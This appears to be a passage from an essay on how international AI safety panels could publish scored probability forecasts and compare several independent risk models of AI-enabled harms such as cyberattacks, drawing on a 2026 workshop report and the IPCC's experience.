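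Some of the most useful forecasts would offend governments or companies. A UN panel can hardly publish a 70% chance that a member state will break its promise on AI safety. A forecast that a particular company will have a serious accident could damage its business, and four of the panel's members work for large American technology firms. If the panel published forecasts under members' names, governments could put pressure on their own nationals. Anonymous forecasts would avoid that, but readers couldn't tell which members had good judgement.

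Ministers may also treat any probability under 50% as assurance that the event won't happen. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for weapons risk, and OpenAI raised it. A panel could make this misreading less likely by saying what a government might prepare for when the probability is 10% or 30%, but that would come close to recommending policy.

The UN AI Panel has a further problem, because its mandate is to assess existing research and its members' own probabilities would arguably be new research. The International AI Safety Report could publish probabilities first, since Bengio has the final say on its text and it already cites other people's forecasts. The UN panel could then assess that record as published evidence. Publishing probabilities would be politically difficult for both, but it would help them answer critics who call them alarmist. They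 can now reply only by citing their members' reputations. After a few years of scored forecasts, they could show whether events had usually been better or worse than they expected.

### Several models of the same risk

Panels need another method for harms that have never happened. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts who discussed how to estimate such harms. A risk model divides a harm, such as a cyberattack, into steps and gives each step a probability. For example, if an attack has three independent steps and criminals succeed at them 50%, 40% and 50% of the time, the whole attack works 10% of the time. If AI raises those figures to 70%, 60% and 70%, the attack works 29% of the time.

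But the steps are rarely independent, because an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. In the extreme case, where success at the hardest step guarantees success at the others, the attack would work 60% of the time. A risk model with ten uncertain quantities has 45 pairs that might be linked, and most existing risk models leave these links out.

The workshop's participants largely agreed that the field should have several risk models instead of one. If independent teams get similar answers from different assumptions, readers can be more confident. If the answers differ, the difference shows which assumption matters most. Teams that disagree about the yearly damage may still agree on which safeguard would prevent the most harm, which may be all a government needs to know.

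Climate scientists have long compared models in this way, but their models shared ideas and code, and several projected too much warming. AI risk models could easily share errors too, since the teams building them rely on the same few tests and a small pool of experts. Some teams now use language models to simulate experts, so one model's bias could affect several estimates. The IPCC could correct for its models' overestimates by checking them against measured warming. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that AI risk modellers have no such check, because the catastrophes they model have not occurred.

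Researchers can still test parts of a model, for instance by running trials of how much AI helps novice hackers and comparing the results with the model's figures. Jackson and colleagues also recommend listing every assumption with its evidence, and revising a model both on fixed dates and whenever a much more capable AI system appears or an assumption fails. They warn that many current models cover only some of the ways harm could happen, so their totals may be lower limits. The IPCC did not label its 2007 sea-level range as a lower limit, and officials took it as complete.

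Someone would have to compare the risk models, and participants saw the appeal of giving that task to a body like the IPCC. But they worried that governments and AI companies would press it to play down the risks. They also thought that no organisation should both sell services to developers and audit them. Both AI panels could compare models without building any, which would suit the UN panel's mandate. So far they would have little to compare, because the two leading methods have been developed mainly for cyberattacks, where the data are best, and there are no past cases from which to estimate the chance of losing control of an AI system.
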